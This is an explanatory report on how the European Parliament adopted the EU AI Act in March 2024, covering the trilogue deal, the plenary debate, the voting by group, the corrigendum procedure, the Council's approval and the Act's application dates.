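# The European Parliament's adoption of the AI Act, 13 March 2024

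## How the December 2023 agreement came before Parliament

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed it almost three years earlier. Parliament's negotiators had settled the wording with the member states in December 2023, and the full Parliament voted on it as a single amendment.

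The Act regulates AI according to how risky its use is. It bans some practices, including social scoring, manipulation of people's behaviour, and the untargeted scraping of facial images for recognition databases. High-risk systems, such as software for hiring, credit or policing, may go on the market only if they meet conditions on data, documentation and registration. Limited-risk systems are subject to lighter transparency duties, such as making sure people can find out that AI generated a piece of content. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. Their providers must keep technical documentation, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most powerful models have extra duties. A company that engages in a banned practice risks a fine of €35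 million or 7% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### The ordinary legislative procedure

The Act went through the ordinary legislative procedure, the usual way of making EU law. The Commission writes a proposal, and Parliament and the Council, where member states' ministers vote on laws, must then both approve the same text within three readings.

Parliament acts first. At first reading it can adopt its position by a majority of the votes cast, and neither it nor the Council faces a deadline. If the Council approves that position unchanged, it becomes law. Otherwise, the Council adopts its own position and a second reading begins. As the European Parliament explains in *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*, each institution then has three months, which can be extended by one, and Parliament can amend or reject the Council's text only with an absolute majority of all its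 Members. An absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against amending or rejecting the text. The third reading, conciliation, is a formal negotiation over a joint text.

The two institutions nearly always reach agreement earlier, in trilogues, which are closed negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The EU treaties do not mention them. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing by Parliament's research service, dates the first trilogues to 1994 and 1995 and their spread to the Treaty of Amsterdam, which first allowed the institutions to finish a law at first reading. They finished 89% of laws at first reading in the 2014 to 2019 parliamentary term and 86% in the next term, when the AI Act passed. The rest of the laws in that later term passed at an early second reading, where Parliament approves the Council's position without amendment, and none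 went to a third.

Del Monte gives several reasons why Parliament and the Council routinely negotiate laws in trilogues. A small team can bargain with less time and effort than a full chamber and all the governments, especially over a long and technical file. Some researchers think the Council also liked trilogues because they resembled its own way of working, out of public view. The EU's Ombudsman and Court of Justice have criticised this secrecy. The Court has also observed that Parliament and the Council adopt most trilogue agreements without substantial amendment, so most Members have their main influence on a law before the trilogues, when Parliament decides what its negotiators should ask for.

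### Two rapporteurs and a negotiating position

The rapporteur leads those negotiators. This Member drafts Parliament's report on a bill and steers the bill through every stage. Shadow rapporteurs follow the bill for the other political groups and join the negotiating team. The AI Act had two rapporteurs. Brando Benifei, an Italian in the Socialists and Democrats group (S&D), represented the internal market committee (IMCO), and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian in the liberal Renew group, represented the civil liberties committee (LIBE).

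The Act's legal bases partly explain why two committees shared it. Most of its rules rest on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which is used to keep national rules from fragmenting the internal market. The restrictions on police use of biometrics rest on Article 16, which concerns personal data. IMCO is responsible for the internal market and LIBE for data protection. Under the joint committee procedure, the two deliberated together and produced one report, which the European Parliament (2023) published on 22 May 2023. Five other committees, including those for industry and culture, gave opinions.

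The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council unanimously adopted its position on 6 December 2022. Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, and went much further than the Commission or the Council. Agence Europe reported in *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban* that the main dispute was over remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces on camera. The Commission had wanted to let police do this live in exceptional cases, such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Parliament rejected amendments from the centre-right European People's Party to restore those exceptions. The June text also banned predictive policing systems and emotion recognition by police, at borders, at work and in education. It would have required providers of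 general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks and to register their models before selling them in Europe.

That vote did not complete the first reading. Normally, once Parliament has approved an amended proposal as a whole, its President declares the reading concluded and the text goes to the Council. But the rules allow a rapporteur to ask that the file return to committee for negotiations. Tudorache did so straight after the vote on the proposal, and the chamber agreed, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act (vote)* (2023) records. The June text therefore became a negotiating mandate, and Parliament did not adopt its one formal first-reading position until March 2024. A footnote to that position stated that it replaced the June amendments.

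### The trilogues

The first trilogue took place on the day of the June vote. Further rounds on 18 July and 2–3 October dealt mostly with the less controversial parts, and on 24 October the negotiators agreed how to decide whether a system counts as high-risk. The hardest questions were still open a month later. At the time, Spain held the Council's six-month rotating presidency, which negotiates for all the member states. On 24 November the presidency sent the other governments a note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which listed twelve topics for the last round, including the bans, the exceptions for police and the general-purpose models.

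That round began on 6 December and ended shortly before midnight on 8 December. Accounts of its length range from 36 to 38 hours; Agence Europe put it at more than 37. Benifei and Tudorache presented the result at a joint press conference with Carme Artigas, the Spanish secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market.

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a presidency note of 26 January 2024, gives the fullest account of the concessions each side made. The presidency was asking governments to accept the deal, so it had reason to stress what the Council had kept, but the note still shows clearly that both the Council and Parliament made concessions.

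On policing, Parliament lost its ban without exceptions. The agreed text prohibits live biometric identification by police in public spaces but lists cases in which they may use it, under safeguards. Identification from recordings, which Parliament had also wanted to ban, became a high-risk use. Police need authorisation for it from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision a court can review, and they may obtain it up to 48 hours afterwards. Parliament in return got several bans that the Commission had not proposed, though most of them in narrower form than it had asked for:

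- The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.
- The ban on predictive policing covers only assessments of a person's risk of offending that rest solely on profiling or personality traits.
- The ban on untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases came through without such limits.

Parliament also obtained a requirement that some users of high-risk systems assess the effect on fundamental rights before using them. It applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, banks and insurers. The Council's position had not included this requirement. In November the Council presidency told governments that some form of it was "absolutely necessary" for an overall agreement, and in January it assured them that the "light version" in the text would be relatively easy to comply with.

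For general-purpose models, the negotiators settled on two tiers. Every provider must meet documentation and transparency requirements. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them against cyberattack and report serious incidents. The negotiators set the initial threshold for this second tier at 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, used in training. The Council's mandate had set it at 10^26, which would have covered fewer models, and Parliament had initially wanted it lower than 10^25. The Commission can also designate individual models as posing systemic risk, and it must adjust the threshold as the technology changes.

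### The governments' promise

The agreement negotiators reached in December was provisional and bound no one until Parliament and the Council both approved it. Officials spent January bringing the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, into line with the articles. Belgium, which had taken over the Council presidency, then submitted the complete text to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors that prepares the Council's decisions.

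Several governments were unhappy with the December agreement. France, supported by Italy and Germany, objected above all to the rules for general-purpose models, according to ANSA's *EU countries reach agreement on AI* (2024). It feared that Europe would fall behind in developing the technology and that the summaries of training material would expose trade secrets. In Germany, the resistance came from the liberal FDP, a member of the governing coalition. Austria, by contrast, thought the text was too weak on data protection and too permissive toward police.

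On 30 January Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, signalled that Berlin would support the agreement, and France came to support it soon after. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reported few last-minute changes to the text and quoted a source who said an accompanying declaration had met some governments' wishes. In that declaration, *Statement of the Commission on the AI Act implementation work* (2024), the European Commission promised an expert group of national authorities to help avoid duplicate procedures for products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. It also promised a template for the training summaries that would balance trade secrets against the rights of copyright holders, and said it would consider how quickly models were improving when it updated the criteria for classifying them.

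These assurances were modest. IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act* (2024) reports that, according to a spokesman for Wissing, Germany asked the Commission to clarify that the Act does not apply to AI in medical devices. The Commission offered guidance on how the Act and the medical device rules fit together, but not an exemption. France's main gains were largely in the text already. The presidency's note of 26 January mentions both the duty to update the threshold and a recital on trade secrets. The doubters seem to have accepted the agreement hoping to influence how the Commission would apply it.

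On 2 February 2024 the ambassadors confirmed the text, unanimously according to press accounts. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2024) notes statements by Austria, Slovakia and the Commission. The Slovak Republic (2024) asked for a clearer definition of an AI system and said that, in its view, member states remained free to regulate people's private use of AI.

The ambassadors also authorised their chair to write to Parliament, and the letter went out the same day. It promised that the Council would approve Parliament's first-reading position if that position matched the agreed text exactly, apart from revision by the lawyer-linguists, who check that a law is legally sound and consistent across all official languages. The Act would then become law in those words. The Council did not give its formal approval until May, but Parliament now knew the one text that the Council had promised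 to approve.

### Amendment 808

Under Parliament's rules, the two committees then had to approve the agreement as a whole in a single vote. IMCO and LIBE did so jointly on 13 February, by 71 votes to 8 with 7 abstentions. Baccini (2024), in *A new decisive step for the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, reported that Tudorache joked about the long nights of negotiation, saying "we did not deserve to suffer so much." At that point people in Parliament expected the plenary vote on 10 or 11 April, but it took place a month earlier, before the lawyer-linguists had finished their work on the text.

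The committee chairs, Anna Cavazzini of the German Greens for IMCO and Juan Fernando López Aguilar of the Spanish Socialists for LIBE, put the agreement before the full chamber by tabling it as Amendment 808. The amendment rewrote all of the Commission's 2021 proposal, which was formally still the text before Parliament. Its number presumably continues the series of amendments to the same report from 2023. Nobody tabled a further amendment, according to the Council of the EU's information note of 18 March, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024).

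The Rules of Procedure (European Parliament, 2021) give such an agreement priority over other amendments and put it to a single vote. A political group, or enough Members, can ask the chamber to vote on amendments instead, and Members can then demand separate votes on individual parts. With a single vote and no rival amendment, a Member who liked the rules on chatbots but disliked those on facial recognition could only accept the whole text, reject it or abstain.

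If the amendment had failed, the President would have set a new deadline for amendments and called another vote at a later sitting. But any change Parliament then made would have reopened the negotiation with the Council. France and Germany had only just dropped their objections there, and the European elections were due in June.

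## The debate of 12 March and the vote of 13 March 2024

Parliament debated the Act in Strasbourg late on the afternoon of Tuesday 12 March and voted the next day. Since Amendment 808 was the only item to vote on, most speakers explained their position and said what should happen next. The European Parliament's verbatim record has 29 people speaking about the Act in ten languages; quotations from languages other than English are translations. Only five of the 29 argued against the text, mainly because of the exceptions that let police use facial recognition. Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024) also describes an approving chamber, with many Members praising what their negotiators had won.

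### The rapporteurs

Benifei opened in Italian and presented the Act as the world's first binding law on AI. He credited Parliament with the bans, which he expected to apply by the end of the year (they took effect in February 2025). He said employers and schools would have to stop using emotion recognition, and nobody could use biometric data to infer a person's ethnicity, religion or politics. He also said that an algorithm would not be able to predict whether a particular person will commit a crime, although the agreed ban is narrower than that.

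Much of his speech concerned work. He said employers would always have to inform workers about the AI systems they use and involve the unions. He mentioned software that sorts CVs and systematically discriminates against women and non-white applicants. The high-risk rules, with their checks on data quality, cybersecurity and human oversight, were meant to stop this. He also promised that invisible watermarks would let devices recognise deepfakes, and that copyright holders would gain protection when developers use their works. He wanted the next Parliament to go further, with a directive on AI in the workplace.

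Tudorache, speaking in English, thanked the Commission for proposing the law when nobody else in the world was considering one, and the shadow rapporteurs for turning more than 3,000 amendments into a single mandate. He then said of Parliament's negotiating partner, "I would thank the Council if they were here, but they are not." The Council's absence had no legal effect because the ambassadors had already promised in writing to accept the text.

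Tudorache saw the Act as a starting point for governing AI and spent most of his time on what should follow. He said the EU had passed several digital laws in one term and now had to make them work together. He wanted its new AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the most powerful models, to link up with equivalent bodies in the United States and Britain, and later with others, so that governments could respond jointly to unforeseen developments. He also wanted the EU to use its diplomatic influence to export its rules, which he called a strategic priority for the next term.

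He ended with artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which he meant AI more intelligent than a human being. He said it would open "infinite possibilities" and raise ethical and even existential questions, and that Europe had to prepare for it. He said the Act contained a first answer, but governance would have to adapt to sudden leaps in the technology. He did not say which provisions he meant, but the closest are probably the extra duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

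### Breton's four points

Thierry Breton spoke for the Commission, in French. He recalled December's 38-hour trilogue, which he called the longest in the history of the EU institutions, and defended the result on four grounds.

The first was the balance between managing risk and promoting innovation. He said the law regulates AI only where there is a risk and leaves the low-risk majority of uses free of barriers.

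His second point was the binding framework for general-purpose models, which he credited Parliament with initiating. He said the law would not have been effective without rules for the large models. The two tiers of duties, he argued, avoided an excessive burden on developers and gave the many small companies that build on these models more information about them.

The third point was transparency about generated content. Publishers would have to label AI-generated text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, and deepfake audio and video would also need labels.

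He ended with enforcement, which he said set the Act apart from the many voluntary frameworks elsewhere. National authorities would supervise the market, and the AI Office, in his department, had already begun recruiting.

Most of the law would not apply for some time, so Breton offered the AI Pact, under which companies and other organisations voluntarily apply the main provisions early. More than 350 had joined. He said that, through the Pact, the legislation would help protect that year's elections immediately. But this protection depended entirely on what the participants chose to do, since no duty in the Act could bind anyone before the European elections in June.

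He also answered the charge that Europe only regulates. He said the EU already hosted three of the world's ten most powerful supercomputers and would soon acquire two more that would rank in the top five. The Commission planned "AI factories" around these machines to give start-ups access to computing power, data and specialists.

### Why the other groups supported it

The supporting groups agreed that AI needed rules, but they liked different things about these ones.

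For the European People's Party (EPP), Deirdre Clune of Ireland welcomed the legal certainty and level playing field that common rules would give companies. Her German colleague Axel Voss, speaking for the legal affairs committee, was much less enthusiastic. He said such a complicated law would suit a leading AI nation, "but we are not one", and warned the EU against becoming the world's parking-ticket office. He said the EPP considered the Act sensible only if further steps followed. He asked for quick guidelines on its unclear wording, a single interpretation across the EU, a clean-up of overlaps with other laws, and better access to training data, including personal data. Pablo Arias Echeverría of Spain argued that the EU's laws on online platforms had been necessary but late, whereas this time Europe was early.

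Petar Vitanov, speaking for the Socialists and Democrats, cited a Eurobarometer survey in which 87% of respondents wanted protection from risky or unethical digital technology. He called the Act one of the most heavily lobbied pieces of EU legislation. He said that there "probably are" shortcomings, but blamed the Council for them rather than any failure by Parliament to fight. In his view, the Council owed citizens more openness. Juan Fernando López Aguilar, who had co-signed Amendment 808, hoped the AI Office would grow into a European agency that could force the technology giants to comply.

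Renew's speaker, Svenja Hahn of the German FDP, gave the most mixed speech among the Act's supporters. She judged the Act by three demands she had made three and a half years earlier: to promote innovation, strengthen civil rights and harmonise the single market. She welcomed the internationally aligned definition of AI and the regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test systems under supervision. But she said the Act left bureaucracy and ambiguities that large technology companies would handle more easily than small ones. On civil rights, she said Parliament had failed to overcome governments' resistance to a ban on live biometric surveillance, though it had put legal hurdles in the way of such surveillance. Dita Charanzová, a Czech member of the same group, supported the Act on the understanding that it "must not tie the hands of our companies".

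The Greens had wanted a stricter law. Kim van Sparrentak of the Netherlands would have liked binding environmental standards, bans without loopholes and mandatory testing for all large language models instead of only the largest. She still called the vote revolutionary because, she said, governments could no longer brand someone a fraudster based only on a calculation. Sergey Lagodinsky of Germany admitted that the law was weaker than Parliament had wanted, but thought it much better than "an AI Wild West".

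Some members on the right also supported the act. Kosma Złotowski, a Pole speaking for the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), listed what his group had obtained, including an exemption for research and development and lighter burdens for small and medium-sized firms. His Italian colleague Vincenzo Sofo praised the bans on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work as a defence against a surveillance society. He then attacked Google's image generator as too "politically correct" to draw white men.

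Jean-Lin Lacapelle of France spoke for Identity and Democracy (ID), the group furthest to the right. He called the law necessary, citing a fake video of Marine Le Pen, his party's leading figure, that a spokesman for President Macron's party had circulated. He was glad that police could use AI to look for kidnapping victims and investigate terrorist threats, and that Parliament had rejected a proposal from the left to ban systems that predict illegal border crossings.

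Van Sparrentak had told the chamber she was proud of the "clear limits" on facial recognition in public spaces. She and Lacapelle both welcomed the compromise, a ban with exceptions for police, but for opposite reasons.

More Members wanted to speak than time allowed, and Seán Kelly of the EPP protested to the chair, Jan-Christoph Oetjen, about being left out. Tudorache closed by asking whether the Act struck the right balance between protection and innovation, protected citizens well enough and could keep up with the technology, and he answered "absolutely, yes" to all three questions.

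### The result

The vote on the AI Act was third on a list of 133 roll-call votes on 13 March. The first two concerned the European Media Freedom Act, another trilogue agreement. Some Members had asked the chamber to vote on individual amendments to that act, and it refused by 535 votes to 56, according to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024). The list contains only one vote on the AI Act, on Amendment 808. In that vote, Parliament adopted its first-reading position and instructed its President to forward the text to the Council, the Commission and the national parliaments, according to the published resolution (European Parliament, 2024).

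Of Parliament's 705 Members, 618 voted and 87 did not. The totals by group come from the page *Artificial Intelligence Act* on HowTheyVote.eu, a website that compiles Parliament's official voting data.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (EPP) | 153 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Socialists and Democrats (S&D) | 129 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Renew Europe | 80 | 2 | 7 | 13 |
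| Greens/European Free Alliance | 58 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 38 | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| Identity and Democracy (ID) | 41 | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Non-attached Members | 20 | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| The Left | 4 | 21 | 4 | 8 |
| **Total** | **523** | **46** | **49** | **87** |

Abstentions do not count towards the majority of votes cast that a first reading requires, so the relevant comparison is 523 to 46.

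The EPP, S&D and Renew supplied 153 + 129 + 80 = 362 votes in favour, enough to pass the Act without the Greens or the right. If all 241 Members from the other groups who took part had joined the three opponents inside the EPP and Renew in voting against, the Act would still have passed by 362 to 244. The three groups' votes also exceeded the 353 needed for an absolute majority of 705, so the Act would have passed even if every absent or abstaining Member had voted against it too.

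The final text received 24 more votes in favour and 18 more against than were cast in the June 2023 vote reported in IAPP's *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*, while abstentions fell by almost half.

### Who voted against and who abstained

The Left cast 21 of the 46 votes against the Act and was the only group in which most voting Members opposed it. Another six came from the Greens: two French Members and all four Members from the Pirate parties, which campaign on digital civil liberties. One of the Pirates, Patrick Breyer of Germany, had attacked the Act in the debate as a guide to introducing mass surveillance. Three Catalan separatists also voted against, including Clara Ponsatí, who had reminded the chamber that Spain had spied on Catalans with the Pegasus software. These Members cast 30 of the 46 votes against, so most of the opposition seems to have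 come from those who thought the Act too permissive, judging by the Members who explained their position.

The abstentions came mostly from the right and the liberals. The ECR split largely by national party. Members of Poland's Law and Justice and of Brothers of Italy voted for the Act, while Spain's Vox, the Flemish nationalists of the N-VA and the Czech Civic Democrats abstained. Five of Italy's seven abstentions came from the Five Star Movement, whose Members belonged to no group.

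German Members cast 61 votes for and 5 against, and their 19 abstentions were more than a third of the Parliament's total. Nine of the abstainers came from the AfD, a far-right party then in the ID group. All five FDP Members abstained, including Oetjen, who had chaired most of the debate, and Hahn, who had spoken in it for Renew. Their party had also resisted the deal in Berlin. Its minister, Wissing, signalled a change of course in January, but this did not persuade the Members in Strasbourg. The other five abstainers were two members of the Bavarian CSU, two from Die Linke and Engin Eroglu of the Free Voters.

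The only EPP vote against also came from a German, Markus Ferber of the CSU. A fourth CSU Member, Monika Hohlmeier, voted for the Act but later registered that she had meant to abstain. Parliament lists such corrections, but they do not change the result.

French Members voted 65 to 7 in favour, with one abstention. Despite the French government's earlier resistance, no French Member of Renew, the group that includes President Macron's party, voted against or abstained. All seven French votes against came from The Left and the Greens, whose objections were very different from the government's.

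Christine Anderson, one of the nine, gave the AfD's reasons for abstaining in *AI* (2024), written six days after the vote. She argued that every useful application of AI could also be turned to harm, including by governments. Police might search whole populations instead of looking for specific criminals, and banks might monitor the payments of people the state disliked. She also warned that over-regulation could put Europe further behind economically. She called the text "imprecise and flawed" and complained that the other parties had blocked her side's amendments, but she thought that rejecting it would have meant giving up regulation altogether, including for high-risk technology.

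That last argument is weak. Defeating Amendment 808 would probably have delayed the law, but would not automatically have ended it. Nine votes could not have defeated the amendment either, since it would have passed by 523 to 95 even if all 49 abstainers had voted against it.

The AfD members also differed in their explanations. Markus Buchheit, another of the nine, argued that the EU was too slow to regulate AI and should leave it to individual countries, according to Brussels Signal's *‘Digital enforcer’ Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act*. Anderson's statement does not object to the EU making rules on AI. Her fear of police surveillance also contrasts with the speech of Lacapelle, the speaker for her own group, who had welcomed the police exceptions. The French and most of the Italians in ID voted for the Act.

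### Claiming the credit

Parliament's President, Roberta Metsola, said the law would let Europe lead the world in digital innovation on the basis of democratic values, as DW's *European Parliament gives final approval to landmark AI law* (2024) reported. Breton posted "Democracy one, Lobby zero" online and added that the EU was regulating "as little as possible", but as much as needed.

Benifei and Tudorache held a press conference after the vote. Kroet, in *Lawmakers approve AI Act with overwhelming majority*, quoted Benifei calling it "a historic day" and saying the text reflected Parliament's priorities. Tudorache again talked about promoting the rules abroad with like-minded partners.

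The political groups competed for credit. The S&D had its statement, *World's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence becomes a reality, thanks to S&Ds*, ready before the vote. In it, Benifei claimed that his group had defended fundamental rights in every round "without making any concessions". This is hard to reconcile with the exceptions for police use of facial recognition that Parliament accepted in the trilogues. Renew Europe's *AI Act* (2024) listed the rules for general-purpose models, the sandboxes and "a ban on predictive policing" among what Renew had worked for. It also quoted Hahn welcoming a legal framework for developers, but did not mention that she had just abstained.

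Greens/EFA (2024) were more exact about predictive policing, mentioning a ban on "certain instances" of it. But van Sparrentak went further on chatbots than she had in the chamber, saying that the largest new models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, would "have to be fully tested" before entering the EU. The Act makes providers responsible for evaluating these models and does not require a public authority to approve them first.

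Clune called the Act perhaps the most significant legislation to come from Parliament in five years, in a statement from the EPP Group's Irish delegation (*World's first rules governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). She expected it to make companies accountable for the AI they develop, and urged European leaders to do more to promote the use of AI in education, health care and climate policy.

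Parliament's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, called the law a landmark but noted that lawyer-linguists still had to check it and the Council still had to endorse it. ANSA's *European Parliament approves world's first AI law* (2024) described the governments' approval as a formality.

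## The corrigendum, the Council's approval and publication

The text that Parliament approved on 13 March 2024 was still legally a draft. A footnote to its title stated in capitals that it had "not yet undergone legal-linguistic finalisation". Two days before the vote, Agence Europe had reported that Members would decide on a provisional version that still had to be translated and corrected by the lawyer-linguists. The text also had gaps. For example, a recital on people who work through online platforms referred to "Directive (EU) 2024/…", with a note for the Official Journal, the EU's law gazette, to insert the number.

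Parliament voted before the lawyer-linguists had finished because its term was about to end. Its last session ran from 22 to 25 April, and the European elections were held from 6 to 9 June. The lawyer-linguists had to check 180 recitals, 113 articles and 13 annexes in all the EU's official languages, and these versions have equal legal force. If Parliament had waited for them and they had finished late, the vote would have passed to newly elected Members, many of whom had played no part in the December deal.

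Parliament therefore took the political decision first and left the language check for later. In its press release of 13 March, Parliament said the check should finish before the end of the term, through "the so-called corrigendum procedure". Parliament was also rushing to pass many other laws, and adopted 73 legislative acts in the April session alone, according to the Council of the EU's *Resolutions and Decisions adopted by the European Parliament* (2024).

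### Rule 241

A corrigendum formally corrects errors in a text that Parliament has already adopted. The AI Act needed one because any change the Council made to the wording, even to a comma, would have led to a second reading. Parliament therefore had to adopt the lawyer-linguists' corrections before the Council could approve them.

Rule 241 of Parliament's Rules of Procedure, in the European Parliament's version of November 2023, sets out the steps:

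1. If Parliament agreed the text with other institutions, its President first obtains their consent to the corrections.
2. The President refers a draft corrigendum to the committee responsible, which checks that there is an error and that the draft corrects it properly.
3. The committee submits the corrigendum to Parliament, and the chair announces it at the next session.
4. Parliament counts as having approved it unless a political group, or enough individual Members, ask for a vote within 24 hours of the announcement.

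The rule sets the number of Members at the "low threshold", one-twentieth of Parliament, which was then 36 of the 705 Members. If the chamber rejects the corrigendum, it goes back to the committee, which can propose an amended version or close the procedure.

Any of the seven political groups could therefore have forced a vote on the AI Act's corrigendum, including The Left, most of whose voting Members had opposed the law in March. But the vote would have covered only the corrections. Rejecting them would have left Parliament's March position in place, with its errors, and probably delayed the Council's approval, because the Council had promised in February to accept the text as revised by the lawyer-linguists.

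The corrigendum is dated 16 April. Parliament issued it in several languages, including a Spanish version, *Corrección de errores de la Posición del Parlamento Europeo* (2024). IMCO and LIBE, the two committees responsible, had less than a week to check it before the session opened on 22 April. No one asked for a vote, and Parliament approved the corrigendum on 24 April, as reported in Agence Europe's *Latest translated version of ‘AI Act’ approved by MEPs* (2024).

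### What the corrigendum changed

This corrigendum replaced the whole text, whereas most list a few mistakes and their corrections. The English version, held in a French university archive as the European Parliament's *ToC of AI Act Final version* (2024), states that "the above position is corrected as follows" and then sets out the regulation again from its title onwards. It does not mark the changes, so a reader has to compare the two versions line by line. The table compares some passages of the March text with the law as later published.

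| Passage | Text of 13 March 2024 | Published law |
|---|---|---|
| Recital 1, purpose | a high level of protection "against the harmful effects of AI systems" | "to protect against the harmful effects of AI systems" |
| Recital 2, EU values | values "enshrined as in the Charter" | unchanged |
| Recital 9, platform work | "Directive (EU) 2024/…", number to follow | "a Directive", without a number |
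| Recital 11, liability of online intermediaries | rules in Directive 2000/31/EC | rules in Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 |
| Article 3(1), definition of an AI system | a system "designed to operate" with varying autonomy | a system "that is designed to operate" with varying autonomy |

The change to recital 11 looks the most important, because it changes which law is cited. Directive 2000/31/EC, the EU's e-commerce directive, used to contain the rules on when hosting services and other online intermediaries are liable for what their users do. The Digital Services Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, took over those rules in 2022 and provides that references to the old articles count as references to the new ones. The citation in the March text was therefore outdated, but it led to the same rules as the corrected one.

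The other changes are grammatical or administrative. Parliament adopted the directive on platform work only in the April session, so the directive had no number to insert in March. The awkward phrase "enshrined as in the Charter" was left uncorrected. None of these edits affects a ban, a duty or a deadline, and the corrigendum does not seem to have changed anything of substance. Parliament and the Council had good reason to avoid substantive changes, which would have reopened the December deal.

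Parliament kept 13 March 2024 as the date of its position, although the exact wording dates from April. In its final form, Parliament's resolution no longer includes the text, only a note that the position corresponds to Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, from smart doorbells to operating systems. Parliament voted on it on 12 March 2024, a day before the AI Act. In both cases Parliament voted before the lawyer-linguists had finished checking the text, but they took longer over the Cyber Resilience Act and did not finish before the elections.

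The new Parliament approved the corrigendum on 17 September, together with corrigenda to nineteen other laws (Regulation Tomorrow, 2024). The full backlog was larger, since on 26 June the second part alone of the Council of the EU's list, *Proposals under the ordinary legislative procedure expected to undergo the Corrigendum Procedure* (2024), covered 25 files.

The Cyber Resilience Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, more than four months after the AI Act. The delay did no lasting harm, because Parliament's first-reading position remained valid after the elections and the new Members only had to approve the corrections. The AI Act would probably have survived a similar delay, but its opponents in the new Parliament would have had another chance to demand a vote. Its deadlines, which ran from its entry into force, would also all have been later.

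### The Council's approval on 21 May

The Council next approves Parliament's position unchanged, under Article 294(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. This requires a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

The Council's secretariat prepared the decision in a note of 14 May, *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2024). The secretariat advised that Parliament's vote reflected the compromise between the institutions and should therefore be acceptable. Coreper agreed on 15 May and passed the Act to the ministers as an "A" item, which the Council approves without discussion because the ambassadors have already settled it.

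The ministers for transport, telecommunications and energy approved the Act at the start of their meeting in Brussels on 21 May. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2024) record no votes against it or abstentions. They record Hungary's votes against three of the four energy laws approved in the same batch, so they would presumably have recorded any opposition to the AI Act too. This fits Agence Europe's *EU Council officially adopts AI Act* (2024), which reported a unanimous vote.

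Two governments added statements to the minutes. France welcomed the Act as the first building block of AI regulation worldwide, but most of its statement was about how the Commission should apply the Act. France repeated its support for the Commission's assurances of 2 February, thereby recording what it expected in return for dropping its resistance.

Austria's statement was much longer and more critical. It questioned whether a law on product markets was the right place to regulate policing at all, because the need for AI and its risks differ so much between the two settings. It considered the exceptions for live facial recognition by police "too far-reaching", and it wanted the Act to ban identification from recordings, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation instead of treating them as high-risk. (The Act does ban some forms of the last two.)

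Austria's most technical objections concerned the regulatory sandboxes for supervised testing. Article 57(12) protects participants from fines if they follow the authorities' guidance in good faith. Austria argued that this conflicts with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has no such exemption and requires data protection authorities to decide on fines independently. It also objected to Article 59(1), which allows developers in a sandbox to reuse personal data collected for another purpose. Austria called this authorisation "blanket" and "indiscriminate", although the article limits reuse to projects in the public interest and sets further conditions.

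Austria's last complaint was about consumers. The Commission can add new uses to the Act's list of high-risk systems, but only within the eight areas already listed, such as employment and policing. Austria warned that the Commission could not add virtual assistants or connected products if they turned out to be dangerous. The government still did not vote against the Act. By then a vote against would have changed nothing, but a statement put its objections on record.

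### Adoption, signature and publication

The AI Act was legally adopted on 21 May, although many news reports had announced its adoption in March. Parliament's vote on 13 March had fixed the position of only one of the two legislators. The minutes of 21 May are the first official record that the act "has been adopted".

Its title, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of 13 June 2024, nevertheless bears a third date, because EU laws carry the date on which the Presidents of Parliament and the Council sign them. The version that ministers approved, the Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2024/… of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), left the number and date blank. Roberta Metsola signed for Parliament on 13 June, four days after the elections ended, and Mathieu Michel, the Belgian secretary of state for digitalisation, signed for the Council. The signature is a formality, and the newly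 elected Members had no say in it.

The Official Journal published the Act on 12 July, and it entered into force on 1 August, the twentieth day after publication. Both came later than expected. In April Agence Europe had thought the law could be in force by the end of May. The Council's press release of 21 May promised publication "in the coming days", but it took more than seven weeks.

### The original timetable

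Entry into force did not mean that companies had to comply at once. Article 113, the last article of the Act, phases in the duties over three years. Eurlexa's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lists these application dates:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The general provisions, including the definitions and the duty to give staff a sufficient understanding of AI, and the bans |
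| 2 August 2025 | The rules for general-purpose AI models, the supervisory bodies and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything else, including the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and fines for providers of general-purpose models |
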